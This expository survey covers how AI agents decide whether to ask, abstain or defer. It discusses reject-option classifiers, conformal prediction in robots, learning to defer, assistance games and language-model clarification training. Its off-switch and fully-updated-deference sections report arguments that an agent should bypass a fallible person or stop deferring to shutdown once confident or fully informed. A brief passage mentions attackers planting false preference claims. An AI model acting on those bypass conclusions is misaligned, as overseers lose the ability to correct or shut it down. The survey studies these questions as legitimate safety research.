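Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied programs that sort inputs into classes but may reject an input, or refuse to classify it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that his model assigns one loss to a wrong classification and another to a rejection. The best program rejects an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the loss from rejecting it.

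If a mistake has a loss of 1, a correct decision 0 and a rejection k, the expected loss from deciding is the chance of being wrong. The program should therefore reject when that chance is above k.

This is the expected-utility threshold from LookOut with simpler numbers. Each correct decision is worth 1, each mistake is worth 0, and asking is worth 1 − k whether or not the user has the goal. With k = 0.2, the assistant asks when the probability that the user has the goal is between 0.2 and 0.8. With k above 0.5, it never asks, because the more likely of the two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

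A designer can also choose an error rate first and then find the threshold that produces it. Suppose an assistant sorts 100 emails. It is 95% sure about 40 of them, 80% sure about 30 and 60% sure about the other 30, and its probabilities are accurate.

| Emails the assistant decides | Expected mistakes | Share of all emails | Share of decided emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
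| The 70 it is surest about | 8 | 8% | 11% |
| The 40 it is surest about | 2 | 2% | 5% |

A designer who tolerates 10% errors has to specify whether that means 10% of all emails or 10% of the emails the agent decides. If the agent decides 70 emails, its errors stay within 10% of all emails but exceed 10% of the emails it decided. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control the second rate, which for a language model is the share of errors among the answers it gives.

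The choice of 70 emails makes sense only if a rejection is 0.2 to 0.4 times as bad as a mistake, whether or not the designer thought about it that way. The choice also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

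### When the answer may also be wrong

Chow's model assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection and doesn't include what happens to the input afterward. When an agent asks a question, the answer may be wrong. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a theorem for this case.

One example is an assistant that remembers its user's preferences. It has recorded that the user likes detailed explanations, but now it reads that the user wants short ones without code. The user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document. The assistant can accept the new claim, reject it or ask the user.

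Write e for the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, κ for the cost of a question, and ε for the chance that the answer is wrong. A mistake costs 1. Asking and then following the answer has an expected loss of κ + ε, so the assistant should ask when

e > κ + ε

If asking a question carries a loss of 0.05 and one answer in ten is wrong, the assistant should ask when its best guess has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If the answers are always right, the condition is the same as Chow's.

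The theorem assumes that asking the question carries a fixed penalty and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The answer must be equally reliable whether the claim is genuine or planted, and its errors must not depend on the earlier conversation. The theorem also assumes that genuine and planted claims are equally common, but the condition above doesn't need this as long as e is accurate.

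Under the assumptions of Hossain and colleagues, the theorem's condition is exact both for agents that follow the answer they get and for agents that combine it with their earlier evidence, although they claim it only for the first kind and caution that the second might do better. Combining the answer with the agent's own guess always means following whichever is more reliable, so the agent ignores a less reliable answer and gains nothing by asking.

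The theorem does not establish how reliable real answers are, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also defines a genuine change partly by what the user later confirms, so the user's answer is correct almost by definition.

The CAPTURE system doesn't apply this condition. It assigns probabilities to six actions, such as revising the stored preference or keeping it, and asks when their entropy is above 1.24, out of a maximum of 1.79. An even split between revising and keeping has an entropy of only 0.69, so the system wouldn't ask, even though its best guess has a 50% chance of being wrong.

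Hossain and colleagues chose the threshold so that the system would ask at most once in twelve interactions, which limits the rate of questions rather than the rate of errors. On their synthetic conversations, it asked in 7.8% of interactions. According to the test's labels, 79% of its questions were needed, and it asked 70% of the questions that were needed.

### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

Conformal prediction can keep to a fixed error rate even when the model's stated confidence is inaccurate. It compares the model's confidence in a new case with its confidence in earlier cases that someone has labelled with the right answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language.

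1. A language model proposes four possible next steps for the robot. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each.
2. Before the robot goes to work, the researchers label the correct option in a set of similar scenarios and record the model's confidence in it.
3. KnowNo sets a threshold that the correct option passed in slightly more than the target share of those scenarios.
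4. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option above the threshold. If one remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

With N labelled scenarios and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the k-th highest confidence in a correct option, where k is (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Suppose α is 0.1 and there are 19 scenarios. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the second-lowest of the 19 confidences. If that is 0.15, the robot handles two new requests as follows.

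| Request | Model's confidence | Options that remain | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring me the apple | Apple 0.88, others below 0.10 | 1 | Acts |
| Put the bowl in the microwave | Plastic bowl 0.55, metal bowl 0.35, others below 0.10 | 2 | Asks which bowl |

If a new scenario resembles the old ones, the model's confidence in its correct option is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking. KnowNo drops the correct option only if that confidence takes one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2/20, so it keeps the correct option at least 90% of the time.

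This argument uses only the ranking, so a badly calibrated model still meets the target but asks more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo produced the right plan 87% of the time with either PaLM-2L or GPT-3.5. It asked for help in 67% of scenarios with PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters regardless of what they stood for.

### What the guarantee leaves out

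The 90% is an average over possible sets of labelled scenarios as well as over new requests. With 19 scenarios, the true rate for a given set has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and tightened the threshold so that the target would hold with 99% probability for their particular set.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over easy and hard requests. If four-fifths of requests are easy and the robot keeps the correct option in 98% of them, it can meet a 90% target while keeping the correct option in only 58% of the rest. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can give an exact guarantee for each prompt from a finite sample without strong assumptions.

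The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, with a target success rate of 75%. It planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help, but it asked at least once in 92% of them. If the model's confidences are accurate, KnowNo minimises the average number of remaining options, which isn't the same as minimising how often the robot asks.

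The guarantee also does not cover mistakes outside the plan. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were right, but it completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee depends, too, on the person answering the robot's questions correctly.

Finally, new cases have to resemble the labelled ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this is hard to ensure when an agent takes many steps, because its earlier decisions change the situations it meets later. Calibrating each step separately therefore doesn't guarantee the result of the whole task. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating on whole sequences, each scored by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tested ways for robots to recognise when they need help, found conformal prediction useful as a diagnostic baseline but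 called for methods designed for policies that extend over time.

### Tests on newer robots

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot generates ten possible movements, and one model predicts the result of each while another describes it in words. Conformal prediction then narrows down a list made up of these descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

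The researchers calibrated the method on 80 scenarios with a target of 85% and tested it on 40. With ambiguous instructions, it raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, or three trials out of 20. In a task with a cup, people had to help during 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control policy disagreed. These figures count a clarifying question as one step of help, so they depend on questions taking people little effort.

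How the model produced its confidences greatly affected how many questions the robot asked. When the model reasoned step by step first, the robot often asked almost every time. The robot asked less, and still met the target, when the model first listed what the user might have meant.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set a limit on failed tasks directly. The models turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each step, a small added network estimates how far the planned movement is from an expert's, and the robot asks for help if the estimate is above a threshold.

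To find the threshold, the researchers run the robot on held-out tasks with each candidate threshold and count the failures. They keep only the thresholds with so few failures that the true failure rate is unlikely to be above the tolerated rate, and choose the one with the fewest requests for help. Suppose a designer tolerates a 20% failure rate, tests ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, and accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad one. A threshold passes only if the robot fails at most nine of its 100 tasks.

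| Model | Success without help | Success with help | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

These are averages over four groups of tasks. The robots met the 80% target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group, and reached 78.9% in the other. The timing of the requests mattered, since π0-FAST reached only 65.5% when it asked equally often but at random.

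These experiments all ran in simulation, and the "expert" was another trained program that always replied at once. A person would hardly tolerate a robot that asked for help at half its steps. The success targets were also modest. For the longest tasks they were 35% or 40%, not far above what the robots managed alone, so they reflect what the robots could reach rather than how much failure a user would accept.

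The robots stored the expert's corrections and consulted them later, so they asked for help less often. But each stored correction changed their behaviour, so the guarantee no longer held for the old threshold and the researchers had to recalibrate on fresh tasks.

### Learning to defer

The methods so far either assume that the person is right or give them the same error rate in every case. Learning to defer estimates where the person errs. It trains two parts, a classifier that makes decisions and a rejector that chooses which cases to hand over. Training minimises the total share of mistakes:

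Loss = P(agent decides and is wrong) + P(person decides and is wrong)

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the best possible handover rule, which is to hand over a case if the person is at least as likely as the agent to be right. This is the CAPTURE condition with no penalty for asking and an ε that varies from case to case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) argues for training the two parts together. To see why, suppose an assistant and a secretary share 100 emails, 70 about work and 30 personal. The secretary gets every work email right but only half the personal ones. The assistant's model is too simple to do well on both kinds and can learn either of two rules.

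| Rule the assistant learns | Work emails right | Personal emails right | Total if it works alone | Total if the secretary takes the work emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% | 81 | 88 |
| Second | 50% | 95% | 63.5 | 98.5 |

An assistant trained alone learns the first rule, because that rule gives the better total without help. If it is trained together with the handover rule, it learns the second and leaves the work emails to the secretary. The secretary handles 70 emails in both cases, but the pair make far fewer mistakes when the assistant and the handover rule are trained together.

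This choice would not arise with a model flexible enough to learn both kinds of email. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains the two parts separately for settings with little data about the experts, and it limits how many cases each expert receives.

The method requires a record of the person's decisions on cases with known correct answers. It also assumes that the person's reliability stays constant, but a secretary who is accurate in the morning may be less accurate after six hours of email. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* treats such changes in reliability as a separate problem.

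Learning to defer fits questions of fact better than questions about what a user wants. Users are usually right about their own wishes, so a rule with no penalty for asking would defer to them on nearly every decision. Adding a penalty κ solves this, since the agent then asks only if the user's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than κ.

### Putting the costs back

An error-rate rule needs no utilities, and conformal prediction doesn't need accurate probabilities either. This is an advantage over Horvitz's rule, which needs both. But counting errors doesn't account for how much harm each one does.

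Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests, 90 to open a calendar and 10 to delete files, and that an unwanted calendar causes a loss of 1 and a wrong deletion a loss of 100. Ten unwanted calendars and ten wrong deletions would both meet a 90% accuracy target, but the total loss would be 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. If asking a question causes a loss of 0.1, an assistant that weighed outcomes would ask before opening a calendar when its chance of error was above 10%, and before deleting a file when it was above 0.1%.

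A designer can set a stricter target for deletions, but conformal prediction then needs many labelled examples of them. A 99% target requires at least 99 examples, and a 99.9% target requires at least 999. With fewer, no threshold can guarantee the target, so the assistant has to keep every option and ask every time. Serious decisions are often too rare to supply many examples. The Fridays, for instance, encountered few meetings with the division director.

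A fixed target also takes no account of how busy the person is, and KnowNo has no plan for a user who doesn't reply.

Risk control, the general method behind Liu and colleagues' procedure, can limit the average of any loss between 0 and 1, not just the share of failures. A designer could score a wrong deletion as 1 and an unwanted calendar as 0.01. The guarantee would still hold without accurate probabilities, but the designer would have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

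## When letting the person decide is the best action: assistance games

A designer who wants to limit an agent's average loss must specify in advance how bad each mistake is, and can get this wrong. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which earns the most by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. They propose an agent that tries to maximize the person's reward without knowing at first what it is.

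### A reward that only the person knows

The model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and an agent. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what they want, but the agent starts with only a probability for each possibility. At each step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and then see what the other did.

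The agent and the person receive the same reward, so the agent benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it. Asking questions, watching the person and accepting corrections can all raise the agent's reward, so the designer doesn't have to reward them separately.

In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and an agent then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. An agent that interpreted this choice literally would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but an agent that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. An agent that assumes people always act as if they were alone would miss such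 hints.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable MDP, an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is what the person wants. The agent needs to track only the current state and its current probabilities for what the person wants, rather than the full history, but such problems are still hard to solve.

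### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a much smaller game to study when an agent would let a person stop it. The agent is considering an action worth U to the person. U may be negative, and the agent has only a probability distribution for it. It has three options:

- Act at once and bypass the person, which has an expected utility of E[U].
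- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the agent off.

A person who always judges rightly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

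Proposing is therefore at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. The proof is the same as the proof that the value of information is never negative, since the agent learns from the person's decision whether U is above zero.

Suppose U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting at once is worth 10, the average. If the agent proposes the action first, the person allows it only when U is positive. This has a 60% chance, and U then averages 30, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes entirely from the harmful actions that the person stops, which have a 40% chance and an average loss of 20.

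### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose the person judges wrongly with probability ε, whatever the stakes. Someone who was always wrong would block every good action and allow every bad one, which is worth −8. Proposing is then worth

(1 − ε) × 18 + ε × (−8) = 18 − 26ε

This falls below 10, the value of acting at once, when ε is above 8/26 (about 0.31). The agent should then bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is right in some cases. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

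People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this by setting the probability that the person allows an action worth U at 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person misjudges an action worth 10 about 27% of the time, but one worth 40 only 2% of the time. In the running example, this person is wrong in about 14% of cases, and proposing is worth about 16.5. If the same share of mistakes were unrelated to the stakes, proposing would be worth only 14.4. An agent given only the person's error rate can therefore undervalue their judgement.

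For a normally distributed U with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a formula for the gain from proposing:

Gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because the person's decision depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. If the decision doesn't depend on U, the first term is zero and the agent has no reason to propose anything.

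A careful person can also be wrong because they lack information. For example, a user may refuse to let an agent delete a folder because they don't know it has a backup, though the agent does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases in which the person and the agent know different things. Letting them communicate never lowers the best reward they can achieve together. But if they can exchange only limited information, communication sometimes makes the agent defer less.

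### When the agent is certain

If the agent knows that U is 10, proposing is worth 10 × (1 − ε), so the agent should bypass anyone who sometimes makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the agent estimates the person's preferences from what they communicate. When the person is imperfect, the agent leaves its off switch alone only if the agent is uncertain.

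Bypassing the person does no harm if the agent is right, but it is dangerous if the agent is confident and mistaken. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −40, and the person misjudges which 5% of the time. If the true chance of the bad outcome is 20%, acting is worth 0, while proposing the action and letting the person decide is worth 7.2. An agent that puts that chance at 1% calculates 9.5 for acting and about 9.4 for proposing, so it acts. If it asked anyway and the person said no, it would raise its estimate of that chance only to 16% and would still expect the action to do more good than harm.

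*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) drops the assumption that the agent has the right reward function and prior (the probabilities it starts with). *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the resulting objection that an agent with a wrong prior about the person's values or rationality can resist correction even in an assistance game. More evidence may not help, because an agent that gives the truth a probability of zero can never learn it.

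A designer might try to prevent this by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the added uncertainty strengthens the agent's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, because it gets worse at choosing what to propose. The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. In their simulations, the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so calibration matters as much in assistance games as it does for Horvitz's rule.

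The off-switch game also leaves out the time the person spends reviewing proposals. In the running example, a proposal gains 8 if the person is always right and 2.8 if they are wrong 20% of the time. If the time needed to review it is worth more than the gain, the agent should act alone. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* accounts for such demands on the person in its own assistance game.

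Leaving an off switch connected takes much less of the person's time than answering a question before every action. The game combines the two in one option, because an agent that proposes an action also waits for a response. In practice, a designer can let an agent act without asking and still require it not to disable the switch.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, an agent might do better by disabling its off switch, learning what it needs and then deciding. If the person in the running example is wrong 10% of the time, proposing is worth 15.4. An agent that could learn U exactly by studying the person, with no loss of utility, would get 18 by deciding alone.

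Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. They raised it as an objection to the assistance-game research of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which produced both 2016 papers. They argue that if people know more than an agent about its true goal, the agent has a reason to learn from them but no lasting reason to obey them. Once it has learned everything it can, it gains nothing by letting them shut it down.

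*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that is built to satisfy human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask which colour people like, but no reason to let anyone stop it making paperclips.

Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent that had learned what people want would only do worse by obeying their mistaken vetoes. In their view, the paperclip AI is dangerous because its prior left out what people want, and better assumptions would fix that. Critics answer that designers want an off switch because they may get those assumptions wrong. If the agent's deference depends on the same assumptions, it may not defer when they are wrong, which is when people most need it to.

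The two sides largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone can write a learning procedure that arrives at the right values given enough evidence. If someone can, it does little harm that the agent eventually stops deferring. If not, the designer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty, such as a rule that it must always obey a shutdown command. *The Veto Variable* also describes Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences that are neutral about how long they keep running. Such agents wouldn't need to be uncertain about their goals.

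### Errors that cannot be undone

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings can't safely learn by trial and error if some mistakes are permanent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked how often such an agent would have to consult a mentor who shows it what they would do in the current situation.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so that advice about one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 100 times has to guess in nearly every section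 and is wrong about half the time, so it has about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe. Asking somewhat more often doesn't help in the worst case, because there could be more sections.

The positive results therefore need further assumptions. The mentor must always be available, and advice about one situation must be nearly right for similar ones. The mentor's behaviour must also belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. The agent follows what it has learned, occasionally asks at random to keep learning, and always asks when the situation is too different from those in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks and its total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, both fall towards zero.

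Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to MDPs in which the agent must also earn a high reward. Over T steps, the number of questions and the shortfall in reward compared with the mentor both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows what this means for the questions if one ignores constant factors, which the theorem doesn't specify.

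| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

These figures are an upper limit for one algorithm, so a better one might ask less. Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent data before it starts, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation. The agent also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The mentor always replies at once, unlike the users of the Electric Elves.

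### Solving a large assistance game

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Each correct block placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

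An assistant trained with PPO, a standard method that learns from reward alone, did not help. Most of its changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

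AssistanceZero needs a simulated person to train with. To create one, the researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and combined imitation of their actions with planning. The simulated builder worked at about human speed. The table shows how much each assistant helped it.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
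| Then trained to imitate a human expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. In one case, AssistanceZero built the walls too high, and after the person removed a single block, it removed the other extra blocks. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with an expert, although it had first trained on 10,000 simulated building sessions.

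The experiment supports the claim that an agent can learn a complex goal by watching and accepting corrections. It didn't test when an agent should ask, because the assistant could only move, place or remove blocks, or do nothing. The game also had no off switch and no penalty for distracting the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) adds that methods like AssistanceZero perform well in tests but have not been proven to learn to play optimally.

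Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, as future work, training language models in a similar game, with messages as the actions. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. If the tasks were too complex to describe in one or two messages, the assistant would get more reward by asking clarifying questions.

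## How language-model agents decide whether to ask

Unlike LookOut, Friday and REVOIR, most assistants built on language models don't calculate utilities. Whether they ask depends on their training, their instructions, and which actions the surrounding software lets them take without approval. Each implies a trade-off, often unwritten, between asking unnecessary questions and making mistakes.

### Why rewarding single replies discourages questions

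Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn high rewards more likely. If the reward depends on each reply alone, a clarifying question earns a low reward because it doesn't yet give the user what they asked for.

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and the model's reward for each turn is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answering immediately earns 0.5 on average. Asking the user which meaning they intended earns 0, even though it would let the model answer correctly on its next turn. If the reward covered the whole conversation and subtracted 0.1 for inconveniencing the user, asking would earn 0.9 and the model would learn to ask.

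Rewarding an agent for completing tasks doesn't teach it when to ask if the tasks are fully specified, because asking can never help. Even when information is missing, a lucky guess can earn as much reward as asking. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, argue that current training doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a reply for its effect on the later conversation. The method simulates how the conversation could continue after the reply and scores the simulated conversations against the user's goal, so the model learns to prefer replies that lead to better conversations. REVOIR runs similar simulations each time it considers a question, whereas CollabLLM runs them during training, so the trained model can reply without them.

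### CIGAsk

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, which separately rewards a model for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. One query is for the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can think, ask a question or answer, and it receives three rewards.

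1. The final answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its wording matches the correct answer.
2. Each question earns a reward for the information in the user's reply. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed. The reward is 0.3 × ln(probability with the reply / probability without it), within fixed limits.
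3. Asking at least once about an ambiguous query earns 0.3. Failing to ask about an ambiguous query, or asking about a clear one, loses 0.3. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus.

In the example, the trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly. If the reply raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward for the question was 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. A model that relied on prompting asked for "more context", but the user repeated the request and the model gave the wrong figure. A reply like that barely changes the probability, so the reward is close to zero.

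The third reward implies a threshold probability. If the chance that a query is ambiguous is q, asking earns 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) on average and answering directly earns −0.3q. Asking is therefore better when q is above one third. If answering a clear query directly also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half. The other rewards and the way training rescales them also affect the threshold the model learns.

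The table shows results for versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 1,952 PACIFIC queries.

| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
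| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the second reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the third reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

The third reward had the larger effect on how often the model asked, while the second made its questions more useful. The average answer score after a question was 0.768 with the second reward and 0.700 without it, although the two versions asked about different queries. When Li and colleagues had the changing model score its own questions instead of using the frozen copy, its answer score fell to 0.607.

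CIGAsk still asks many unnecessary questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so in 100 typical queries the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About three-fifths of its questions would be unnecessary. Whether that is acceptable depends on how disruptive the questions are, which the rewards account for only through the fixed penalty for asking about a clear query.

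The method also needs training data with the ambiguous queries labelled. Each result comes from a single training run, with GPT-4o simulating a cooperative user who knew exactly what the query meant.

### Instructions about the user

A developer can also change how often an agent asks by describing the user in its instructions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW* by running Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of 100 tasks that lacked some information. When the agent couldn't ask, it passed an average of 39.3% of a task's checkpoints.

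| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

Pu and colleagues compare the average gain per question, which was highest with the busy user or no description. A developer choosing between the instructions needs to know how much the additional questions raised the score. The agent asked 62 more questions with no description than with the busy user, and its average score rose by 6.6 points. Over 300 runs, that is about 32 points per additional question. Moving from no description to the waiting user added 80 questions but raised the average score by only 2.3 points, or about 9 points per additional question.

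The agent missed some valuable answers when told to spare a busy user, and asked many more questions of little value when told not to guess. Some of these differences may be due to chance, especially the smaller one.

A phrase such as "very busy" stands in for Horvitz's interruption cost, but the model decides how it affects behaviour, and a developer can't see the threshold it uses. The approach also depends on the model recognising which gaps matter. Sonnet 4.5 did this to some extent, asking 0.99 questions per run when the gap was critical and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was busy. The small model that Li and colleagues prompted to choose for itself asked more often about clear queries than ambiguous ones, so telling it to ask more or less would not have corrected its judgement about which queries needed a question.

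Some models also ignore an instruction to ask, as Gemini 3 Flash did when Gulati and colleagues tested it.

### Permission settings

Permission settings operate outside the model. The software checks each action the model proposes and either carries it out or waits for the user's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires approval for every action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval.

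*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a more selective system from Microsoft. Developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling a page never is, so the agent can do it without asking. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval.

Requiring approval for irreversible actions addresses an agent's lack of authority but does little about its lack of information. An agent that has misunderstood which report the user wants can read the wrong one for an hour without triggering a request, because reading is reversible. An approval request may happen to reveal a misunderstanding, but only if the user can recognise it from the proposed action.

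Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how often each kind of gap stops an agent. Claude sorted the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, where a turn is the agent's work between user messages.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
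| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

The first and third reasons, which together make up 48% of stops, mostly concern what the user wants. Only the last is clearly a permission request. Missing credentials could mean the agent lacks information or lacks permission, since the user may have forgotten to supply a password or may have withheld it on purpose. If the user withheld it, an agent that finds the password in an old file still lacks permission to use it.

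Anthropic also found that experienced users use full automatic approval more often but also interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. But people who reach 750 sessions may always have worked differently from those who gave up early, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

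On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests it can recognise when it is unsure, but Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents appeared irreversible. If that share is typical, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times per thousand actions. This would be far less tiring for the user than approving every action, but the user would have to notice reversible mistakes without being prompted.

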